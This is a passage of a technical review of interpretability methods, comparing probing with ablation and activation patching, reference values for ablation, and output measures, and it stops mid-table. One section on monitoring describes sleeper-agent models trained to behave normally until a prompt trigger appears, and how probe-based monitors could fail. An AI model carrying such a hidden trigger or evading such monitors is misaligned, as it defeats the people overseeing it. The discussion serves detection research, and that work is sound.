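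Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties (rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude, p = 0.871). This is weak evidence, because with six data points only a rank correlation of roughly 0.89 or more would reach the usual threshold for significance. The result also depends on using raw accuracy, which overstates how well the probe does on named entities, since guessing is already 86 per cent accurate there. Ranking the properties by the probe's improvement over guessing gives a correlation of about 0.77 with the accuracy that BERT lost. The experiment therefore shows that decodable information can go unused, but not that decodability is useless as a guide to importance.

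Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, deleting the boundary information lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance does not prove that information is unused, because the model may have a redundant copy or another way to reach the answer.

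Deleting one direction is not enough to test whether a model needs some information. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), removing a single probe direction reduced accuracy more than removing any of 200 random directions along which the activations varied about as much. The direction clearly had an effect, but a new probe could still recover the property afterwards.

More recent experiments show mismatches in both directions between what a probe can decode and what affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the answer, although a probe recovered little about the count. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through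 Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images. Intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5, which could not be inferred from the probe's accuracy because it was the same at every layer.

### Directions that read and directions that write

Two probes can classify equally well even when their directions have very different effects on the model's behaviour. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on LLaMA-2 activations to tell true statements from false ones. One type used logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier. Another, called mass-mean, used the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. The two types were about equally accurate on a set of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

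They then added each probe's direction to the activations while the model judged false statements from that set, and subtracted it for true ones. They expressed the effect as a share of the normal gap between true and false statements, so 1 means a complete switch. With probes trained on statements about cities, the effect shares were:

| Model | Probe | False made to look true | True made to look false |
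|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2-13B | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Logistic regression | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Mass-mean | 0.58 | 0.89 |

Marks and Tegmark explain the difference geometrically. Suppose a model stores truth along the direction (1, 0) and some other feature along (1, 1). If the amounts of truth and the other feature are $t$ and $f$, the activation is $(t + f, f)$. The best way to read truth is to subtract the second coordinate from the first, which recovers $t$ exactly whatever $f$ is, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises truth by 2 and lowers the other feature by 1, so moving along a perfect probe's direction changes both features.

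In the smaller model, the logistic regression direction may have had less effect partly because its step was shorter. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it would lead the probe to classify the average false statement as true. Under this rule, the logistic regression step is at most as long as the mass-mean step, and usually shorter. A comparison between training sets still agrees with the main result. In the same model, adding "smaller than" statements to a training set of "larger than" number comparisons made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced the mass-mean effect from 0.71 to 0.26.

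Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text with likely and unlikely endings, without reference to truth. These probes detected truth poorly on average, but the mass-mean version had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark measured these effects on the Spanish statements, where likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 and the probes are accurate. The effects therefore don't show that an inaccurate probe had found a powerful truth direction.

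SAE features show a similar split. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to an input from features that change the output. For each feature they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. To get the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the change in

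$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The input score is correlational and the output score comes from an intervention.

Among 6,800 features sampled from two Gemma 2 models, 100 per layer, high input scores clustered in the early layers and high output scores in the late ones. Few features scored high on both. One feature that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

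Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens per generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. The score and the measure of success agree partly because both use the same list of tokens. AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, is a fairer test because it rates the text for the intended concept, fluency and instruction following. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, but they compare their results with figures from an earlier paper. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the best filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another, factors of about 1.9 and 1.2.

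Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how much the model relied on them. The two rankings overlapped by about 12 per cent, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, compared with 6 per cent for the same number of probe-only features and 1 per cent for random features. Removing the probe-only features did change the probe's output. So the probe relied partly on features that had little effect on the model's answers, though they had more effect than random features.

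*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports an even sharper split in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing features that fed only the probe changed none of the model's top predictions, while removing features that fed only the output changed all of them. The features had been sorted using estimates of what fed the output, so this result largely confirms that the sorting worked. The output-only groups were also usually larger.

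### How well association predicts effect

Association often carries some information about effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matches 22 known features to their closest counterparts in two SAEs, then removes each counterpart and measures how specifically this affects the known feature. Closer matches tended to have more specific effects, with a correlation of 0.657 between similarity and the logarithm of specificity. The correlation might be weaker within a single ordinary SAE, because the study pooled a good SAE with a deliberately degraded one. One pair had a similarity of 0.92, above the study's threshold of 0.90 for a successful match, but removing the SAE's feature had no effect because it never activated when the known feature was present.

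Features chosen by association can also differ widely in their causal effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selects features associated with tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Removing the selected sets lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and sparse autoencoder type, and by more than removing equally active random sets did.

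*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found that GPT-2 features that responded strongly to one particular name had a specific but modest effect on the indirect object task. Removing one lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 when its name was the right answer, and hardly changed it otherwise. With fifteen removed together, the model still answered 98 per cent of prompts correctly. Individual features had almost no effect in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), which selected 300 SAE features partly because they correlated with whether the model's answers were correct. Removing one changed the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy by an average of 0.0125 percentage points.

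### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, organise the problem with Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association.** Do certain activations predict refusal? A probe can answer this, and a positive answer supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer.
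- **Intervention.** Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? Ablation and patching can answer this for the conditions tested.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, would a given change in the activations have made it refuse?

They argue that evidence from one rung does not justify claims about the next, because several answers remain possible. In the three-component model, $y = h_1h_3$ and $y = h_2h_3$ predict the same observations but opposite results for removing $h_1$. Similarly, activations may predict refusal only because some other concept, encoded in earlier layers, affects both.

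Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims unverifiable without further assumptions about what stays fixed. This seems too strict for a fully specified edit, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the edit and see what happens. But the problem does arise when the claim is about a concept, as in "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful". Many different edits could count as making the model recognise the harm, and they might lead to different responses.

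They classified 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often published claims go beyond their evidence. About half could be read as claiming more than the methods supported, for example when a paper describes a probing result with a verb that implies the model uses the information. The figure depends on how they assigned ordinary verbs such as "encodes" to the rungs. They attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

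Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that an intervention alone does not establish a causal claim either. To conclude from a patching result that a circuit is *the* mechanism, researchers must assume that the circuit includes every causal route, that patching does not activate normally dormant routes, and that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. Combining a probe with ablation requires assuming, among other things, that the ablation removes all the relevant information. Lin and Liu want papers to declare whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed.

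Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score instead. An audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this adds little evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details. Lin and Liu acknowledge that requiring such a section could produce boilerplate.

Reporting an effect size requires fewer of these assumptions than making a claim about mechanism. If setting $h_1$ to zero lowers the score by 3, that is a fact about the model, given the reference value and the output measure. The assumptions are needed to infer that the model computes the sign through $h_1$, or that nothing else could compute it.

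### Screening and monitoring

The main argument for correlational measures is that they need little compute. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses SAEs with up to 131,072 features. Removing each of the largest SAE's features separately on 100 prompts would take about 13 million runs, whereas recording all their activations takes 100. The study therefore selects the 300 features whose activations differ most between conditions, then tests only those by intervention. Between 75 and 300 of them passed the intervention test, depending on the model and SAE.

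Screening helps only if it keeps the important components, and it always drops a constant component like $h_3$. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Tiwari and colleagues improved the screen by combining the probe with statistics on how features activate, which recovered substantially more of the features that mattered. Another option is the output score of Arad and colleagues, which is an intervention but needs only one run per feature.

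A correlation can be enough for monitoring, because a warning system only needs to read something that reliably accompanies the bad behaviour, whether or not it is the cause. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A linear probe separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning it ranked a random triggered input above a random normal one more than 99 per cent of the time. In the three-component model, a monitor that reads $h_2$ predicts the sign of $y$ perfectly.

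But that monitor would fail if new inputs or further training broke the link between $h_2$ and $z$, even if $y$ carried on as before. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that probes built on SAEs fail when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and generating hypotheses, but advise against judging a model's safety from probing results.

Correlation can also reveal differences that effect sizes miss. Removing either $h_1$ or $h_3$ has an effect of 3, so effect size alone can't distinguish them. Only the correlation with $z$ shows that $h_1$ carries the information about the input, while $h_3$ just scales the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* makes the same point about its counting models, where patching identifies the tokens that influence the answer, but a probe is needed to find out whether those tokens contain the count.

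## What the component is replaced with

When a researcher removes a component, the later layers still need a value in place of its activation. The choice of this reference value can change the measured effect severalfold, and sometimes determines whether any effect appears.

In an invented example, a model chooses between two names, each of which is right on half the prompts. One component's activation is 5 when the first name is right and 3 when the second is. Later layers subtract 4 and double the result, so the right name always leads by 2 logits. The table shows how five replacements for that activation change the lead. It also gives the average KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the intact model's and is zero only if they are identical.

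| Value put in place of the activation | Average fall in the right name's lead | Average KL divergence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | 2 | 3.64 |
| Mean over the prompts (4) | 2 | 0.33 |
| Value from a random prompt | 2 | 0.76 |
| Value from a partner prompt with the other answer | 4 | 1.52 |
| Constant that minimises the divergence (4) | 2 | 0.33 |

Replacing the activation with zero does eleven times as much damage, measured by KL divergence, as replacing it with the mean, although neither value contains any information about the prompt. Any activation below 4 favours the second name, so setting it to 0 gives that name a lead of 8 on every prompt. The average lead does not reflect this because the gains on half the prompts offset the losses on the other half.

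Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the information that the activation carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one. The false information can also conflict with the information in other components and produce combinations that never arose in training. In the zero row, deletion accounts for 0.33 of the 3.64 and spoofing for the rest.

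### Zero

Setting a component's activation to zero removes everything it contributes, including any part that is the same on every prompt. This is the right test for someone who plans to prune a head from a model without replacing it.

Setting a component to zero tests how much information it carries against an arbitrary reference point. In the invented model, an engineer could subtract 4 from the component's activation and remove the later subtraction. The model's outputs would stay the same, but the measured effect of setting the component to zero would fall from 3.64 to 0.33. Real software makes this kind of adjustment. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses a standard TransformerLens conversion that moves a constant part of each head's output into a bias shared by the whole attention layer. Setting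 a head to zero then leaves that constant in place.

Replacing a component with zero can also push later layers outside the range of activations they normally receive, where their behaviour is hard to predict. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) warn that both zero and Gaussian noise can do this.

### The average over a dataset

Replacing an activation with its mean measures how much the component's variation across a set of prompts matters. The replacement preserves anything constant across the set, which Miller and colleagues count as an advantage because it isolates a narrow task from background work such as processing grammar. But a constant component, such as $h_3$ in the three-component model, shows no effect.

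The effect of replacing a component with its mean depends on which prompts are averaged. Ji and colleagues describe a component that writes two amounts, one that depends on the position in the text and one that depends on a feature of the context. If that feature never occurs in a synthetic dataset, replacing the component with its mean at each position changes nothing on that dataset. On richer text, the same replacement removes the second amount and can have a large effect. The mean may also be a value the component doesn't normally take. In the invented model, the mean is 4, but the activation is always 3 or 5.

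Setting a component to zero and replacing it with its mean can give very different results. One individual, working in their spare time, trained an SAE on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds to repeated words. Setting head 3 of that layer to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for head 0 and 12 per cent for head 6. Replacing head 3 with its mean raised the activation by 7 per cent. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14 per cent rise from head 2, which had made almost no difference when set to zero. Head 3 therefore appears to drive the feature under zero ablation, but no single head appears to do so under mean ablation.

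This result covers one feature in one layer, and the experimenter cautions against relying on the exact figures. The experimenter attributes it to replacing the component with zero, which they think takes the model outside its normal range. Another possible explanation is that the mean preserved something head 3 adds whenever a pattern repeats, because it was taken over the test prompts, which all contained a repeated pattern. Taking the mean over ordinary text would help distinguish these explanations.

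### Values from other prompts

Replacing the component's activation with one from a randomly chosen prompt measures something slightly different, the effect of the component carrying information about some other input. The replacement value is normal, since the model produced it, but it may not normally occur alongside the rest of the model's activity, because the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt. In the invented model, half the random replacements change nothing and the other half point to the wrong name. The average divergence is therefore more than twice what it is when the mean is used, and all of the excess is due to spoofing.

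Replacing a component's output with its output on a matched prompt measures the effect of one difference between the prompts, such as which name occurs twice. Because the two prompts share most of their words, the replacement is less likely to be inconsistent with the rest of the model's activations. But it can still carry useful information about the original prompt, in which case the measurement misses part of the component's effect. Li and Janson therefore call this partial ablation and use "total ablation" only for replacements that are statistically independent of the prompt.

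Matched prompts can also inflate an effect. A partner with the opposite answer pushes the model towards that answer, which is why the lead in the invented model falls by 4 instead of 2. A neutral partner avoids this push. For example, GPT-2 small can complete "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Researchers make a neutral partner by changing 1812 to 1801, which makes every two-digit completion equally valid. Some behaviours have no obvious neutral partner, and researchers have to design new pairs for each task.

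The choice of words to change also matters. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested several versions of patching on the indirect object task. When they altered only the second mention of the repeated name, patching missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they altered the first two names instead, almost every version found all three.

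### Noise on the input

Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the model's input rather than to the component under study. Meng and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2022, under the name causal tracing, to find where a model stores facts. The researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject in a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". These embeddings are the vectors that represent the subject's tokens at the start of the network, and the noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The researcher then restores clean activations in different parts of the model to see which ones bring back the answer "Paris".

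Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to a prompt's subject with swapping in a similar subject. In GPT-2 XL, they restored several neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was hard to see and only a fifth to a half as high, depending on how many layers were restored. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping tokens concentrated the effects more than noise did.

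Zhang and Nanda also checked whether noise breaks the model's normal mechanism. On clean indirect object prompts, the heads that copy the right name gave it 0.58 of their attention on average. Swapping the repeated name kept this pattern, with the two names exchanged, while noise split the attention between them, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that steer these copying heads fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (an effect share of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). By some output measures, noise also made one early head look harmful, although other evidence indicates it helps. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that earlier results with noise were illusory, but they recommend swapped tokens wherever suitable pairs exist.

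Li and Janson kept causal tracing but replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the prompt's last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas the best group of five layers under noise recovered 20.2 per cent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0 per cent under noise and 1.7 per cent with the constant. Noise reduced the contrast between layers here, but increased it in Zhang and Nanda's test on facts. The results can also change with the amplitude of the noise, so noise has no fixed bias that researchers could correct for.

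### The constant that does the least damage

The trained constant is an example of optimal ablation. Li and Janson start from a specific question: what is the best performance that the model could have achieved on a task without this component? Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's prediction and $M_S(x, a)$ its prediction when component $S$ takes the value $a$. With a loss $\mathcal{L}$, such as KL divergence, that measures the gap between two predictions, the optimal constant is

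$$a^* = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_S(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

The component's effect is the average loss that remains when $S$ takes the value $a^*$ on every prompt.

No total ablation can give a smaller effect than replacing the component with $a^*$, the constant with the lowest loss. If the replacement is independent of the prompt, its expected loss is an average over the losses of the constants it might supply, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean and search for $a^*$ by gradient descent. If the search stops short of the true minimum, the measured effect will be too large.

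They compared the methods on every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. The table's second column gives the optimal effect as a percentage of the effect under each other method, for the median component. The third shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, in which random new names replace the originals.

| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this effect | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
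|---|---:|---:|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with new names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Matched prompt with new names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the effect under zero ablation was about nine times the optimal effect, and the effect under mean ablation was three times. Li and Janson argue that other total ablations overstate importance by these margins. Replacing a component's output with the optimal constant already removes all the information it carried about the prompt, so any further damage under zero, the mean or a random value must come from spoofing.

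The argument is sound if importance means the information that a component carries about individual prompts. But the optimal constant can reproduce a contribution that never varies. If a head raises the logits of all names by the same amount on every prompt, the constant will do the same, and the head's effect will be zero even though the model relies on it. Like arrow strength, optimal ablation loses the sign of an effect, so removing a head that makes the answers worse counts as damage. A constant that minimises one loss may not minimise another, so researchers have to refit it whenever the output measure or the dataset changes.

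As further evidence, Li and Janson compare circuits found by algorithms with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best algorithmic circuit for the indirect object task had a loss only 29 per cent below that of a hand-made circuit of the same size. Under the other methods, algorithms found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85 per cent below the hand-made circuit's. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing had unfairly penalised the hand-made circuit. Their conclusion assumes that the hand-made circuit was close to right, which is part of what such tests are meant to establish.

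### One circuit under different ablations

That same circuit's reputation rested on one particular ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages taken from prompts with three unrelated names, and 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference remained. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other settings:

- Activations from individual three-name prompts, in place of averages, gave lower scores. The difference was statistically significant when they replaced whole components, but not when they replaced only the connections between them.
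- Averaging over more prompts raised the score. The original test used about seven prompts for each sentence template.
- Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially.
- Replacing activations at every token position, instead of respecting the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered it.

Testing connections at specific positions best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. The median score in this setting was well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Some other settings gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues suspect that Wang and colleagues would have been less confident in the circuit if they had seen these scores, and might have included different connections.

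A small compiled model shows that replacement methods can disagree for reasons other than measurement error. Its weights implement a known program that computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The program uses one connection only to give an attention head information about position. This information is the same for every input, so an activation from another prompt also supplies it, and the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zero removes the information, and the program fails.

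Earlier work defined the correct circuit for this model by zero ablation, then tested three search algorithms that rely on values from other prompts. None fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using values from other prompts and had all three algorithms work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

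### Replacing only part of an activation

A researcher can also move an activation part of the way towards the reference value:

$$a_e(x) = (1 - e)\,a(x) + e\,r$$

The component is intact at $e = 0$ and fully replaced at $e = 1$. Small values of $e$ keep the model's activations near their normal range. Testing a series of values shows whether damage builds up steadily or appears suddenly. Some circuit-search algorithms, including one by Li and Janson, use partial replacement because gradient descent can adjust a continuous quantity for many connections at once.

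The effect of a full replacement is hard to estimate from that of a small one. For a smooth output measure such as the logit difference, the change is roughly proportional to $e$ when $e$ is small. KL divergence starts at zero and cannot go negative, so its curve is flat at $e = 0$ and then grows with $e^2$. Replacing 5 per cent of an activation therefore gives about 1/400 of the divergence that full replacement would give if this quadratic growth continued.

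Ji and colleagues compared small and full replacements in Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public training checkpoints, on a task of closing nested brackets. They wanted to connect the effects of interventions with singular learning theory, which describes a trained network by how its loss changes as its parameters move. For each of 144 heads and MLPs, they estimated how sharply the divergence curves upwards as the component's output starts to shrink towards zero. They then checked whether, during training, this curvature rose and fell with the effect of setting the output to zero. The median rank correlation was 0.98 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights, the training step and other factors. It was 0.87 for the 26 components in the bracket circuit.

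These correlations concern changes in one component over time, so they do not show that the effect of a small replacement predicts the size of a full replacement's effect, or that small replacements rank different components correctly. The evidence on ranking is only indirect. At the final checkpoint, an estimate of how tightly the task constrains each component's parameters correlated at about 0.64 with the effects of replacement at every strength from 1 to 100 per cent. The ranking may have stayed nearly the same at every strength, but two quite different rankings can also correlate equally with a third.

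Measuring the curvature involves shrinking an output towards zero, so zero is the reference, even though Ji and colleagues present the curvature as needing no replacement value. Moving the output towards its mean would generally give a different curvature.

### How a patch can work through a dormant pathway

A component can be a single direction in a layer's activations. To patch it, a researcher replaces the activation's coordinate along that direction with its value from another run and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

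A layer with three units is enough to produce the problem. On input $x$ their activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The output ignores the first unit, so that unit is disconnected. The second can affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third does all the work. Now patch the direction that points equally along the first and second units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$:

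1. The original run has $x = 1$, with activations (1, 0, 1) and output 1. The donor run has $x = -1$, with activations (−1, 0, −1) and output −1.
2. The coordinate along $v$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$ in the original run and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ in the donor run. The difference comes entirely from the disconnected unit.
3. To make the original run match the donor along $v$, the patch adds (−1, −1, 0). This gives activations of (0, −1, 1).
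4. The new output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as the donor's.

The patch has switched the output completely without changing the only unit that normally determines it. The disconnected unit supplied the information about $x$, and the patch moved it into the dormant unit, which now has a value it never takes in normal use. Replacing both of the first two units with their donor values gives (−1, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so patching one direction appears to have a full effect even though patching the pair of units that contains it has none.

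An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes into a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space cannot affect its output. Makelov and colleagues searched one such layer for a direction that would change the model's answer on the indirect object task. They found one with a substantial effect, although patching the whole layer did very little. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. A search for large effects can find such directions because it scores them only by how much they change the model's output.

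Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. Consider two units with activations $x$ and $-x$ that cancel when the output adds them together. Patching the first unit changes the output, and it seems fair to say that this unit contributes $x$. But its direction is an equal mix of the difference between the units, which the output ignores, and their sum, which is always zero. The definition therefore counts this ordinary patch of a single unit as an illusion.

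Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Both objections weaken the inference that an explanation is false because its direction has a dormant part, but they don't change the arithmetic of the three-unit example. A direction whose effect far exceeds that of the whole layer still needs a separate explanation, either a dormant pathway or, as with the two cancelling units, another part of the layer that offsets it.

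### Whether any reference value is privileged

Li and Janson consider optimal ablation canonical in a certain sense, because it is the only method that measures the best achievable performance, which is what they want to know. Zhang and Nanda prefer matched prompts because these keep the model's activations normal. Miller and colleagues think the correct method depends on what the circuit includes. They would use zero ablation for a circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only chooses between names.

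Miller and colleagues have the stronger case, since each method leaves a different part of the computation in place. Someone who plans to delete a head needs to know the effect of setting its output to zero, even if most of that effect is spoofing, because deletion will do the same damage to the deployed model. To find where a model handles a particular name, a researcher needs replacement activations from a matched prompt, even though this hides whatever the two prompts have in common.

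Optimal ablation gives the smallest loss that replacing the component with a constant can cause. If that loss is large, the model must be using something about the prompt that the component carries. A large effect under zero ablation doesn't support this conclusion, because the effect under optimal ablation could still be negligible. In that case, the model may only need the component to stay near its usual value.

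## How the change in output is measured and scaled

Removing head A from the invented two-name model lowered its average logit difference from 4.0 to 2.5. A researcher could also measure the effect as a drop in probability, a drop in accuracy or a change in the whole output distribution. They could then report the result in its original units, as a percentage or divided by a standard deviation. These choices can change which of two components looks more important.

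### One logit change in five units

When only two answers are possible, the right answer's probability depends only on the logit difference $\Delta$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

This curve is steep near zero, where the two answers are about equally likely, and almost flat where one answer is much more likely than the other. The table compares two interventions that each lower the logit difference by 1.5 from different starting points.

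| Output measure | Logit difference falls from 4.0 to 2.5 | Logit difference falls from 0.75 to −0.75 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in logit difference | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Right answer's probability | 0.982 to 0.924 | 0.679 to 0.321 |
| Change in its log probability | −0.061 | −0.75 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0.034 | 0.269 |
| Model's top answer | stays right | becomes wrong |

The second intervention's effect is about six times as large as the first's in probability, eight times in KL divergence and twelve times in log probability. The first did not change accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example where adding 2 to a logit raises a probability by either 1 or 40 percentage points. An average change in probability therefore mostly reflects the prompts where the probability was not already close to 0 or 1, even if the component does the same thing on every prompt.

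### What each measure registers

When the measures give different results, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a nearly linear function of that stream, apart from a final normalisation step. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore scores about 1, however strongly the rest of the model favours one name. Components that raise both names' logits equally don't change the logit difference.

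The main weakness of the logit difference is that it can make damage to the model look like restored behaviour. On the corrupted prompts, the invented model gives the wrong name a logit 2.0 higher than the right name's. A patch that broke the model, leaving the two logits equal, would raise the score from −2.0 to 0 and close a third of the gap to the clean score. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits or log probabilities separately, which would show whether the right answer's value had risen.

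Log probability partly avoids this problem, because the right answer has to gain probability relative to every other word. But it can't separate the choice between two names from the decision to write a name at all, and it barely changes once the right answer has most of the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda patched one layer after another of GPT-2 medium in an example about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The log probability levelled off after layer 17. The plain probability rose sharply near the same layer, although the logit difference had risen only modestly.

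Accuracy changes only when the output crosses a threshold. Suppose three heads each contribute 1.5 to a logit difference of 4.0. Removing one leaves 2.5 and removing two leaves 1.0, so the model still answers correctly. Removing the third leaves −0.5, so the model answers incorrectly, and the whole drop in accuracy appears to come from whichever head was removed last. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures when searching for components, but they accept accuracy for testing a finished explanation, because the question may be whether the model gets the answer right.

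KL divergence compares the full output distributions, so it suits behaviours with no obvious pair of answers. It counts any departure from the intact model's output, including an improvement, as well as shifts in probability between words unrelated to the task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) also report numerical problems with it in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

The "right" answer can be defined as the true answer or as the answer the intact model would give. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) scores circuits by agreement with the model's own choice, because it examines whether circuits explain a model's errors. If a model is wrong on 20 per cent of prompts and an intervention corrects all of them, accuracy rises from 80 to 100 per cent while agreement falls from 100 to 80. The same paper extends the logit difference to tasks with several candidate answers by using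 a margin, the right answer's score minus the highest score among the other candidates. Removing a component may change which of the other candidates scores highest, and a comparison with one fixed wrong answer would miss that change.

### Scoring generated text

Refusal and flattery show up over a whole response, so researchers often have the model write full responses, ask a person or another model to judge each one, and report the rate of the behaviour. Rates have the same problems as probability and accuracy. If a random draw between two opening words decided whether the model refused, the refusal rate on a prompt would equal the probability of the refusing word, and a change of 1.5 logits could move it by 6 points or by 36, depending on the starting probability. If the model always picked the likelier word, the rate would change only on prompts where the preference reversed. Judging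 errors also distort the measured change. If a judge mislabelled a tenth of refusals and a tenth of other responses, a true fall of 15 points would be measured as 12.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies refusal with a continuous measure instead of a rate. It takes the steered model's responses as fixed text and measures how much of steering's effect on the logit difference a circuit recovers at each position. It then averages over the positions where the steered and unsteered models would choose different tokens. This captures partial effects that a rate would hide. But because the text is fixed, the score doesn't show what the altered model would have written, which is usually what people worried about refusals want to know.

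### Five scales for one effect

Even with a fixed output measure, the same effect can be expressed as several different numbers. Removing head A changed the output by a mean of 1.5 across the five prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Suppose the clean scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 across prompts.

| Scale | Calculation | Result | What it allows a reader to compare |
|---|---|---:|---|
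| Raw | 4.0 − 2.5 | 1.5 logits | Components of one model, on the same prompts and answers |
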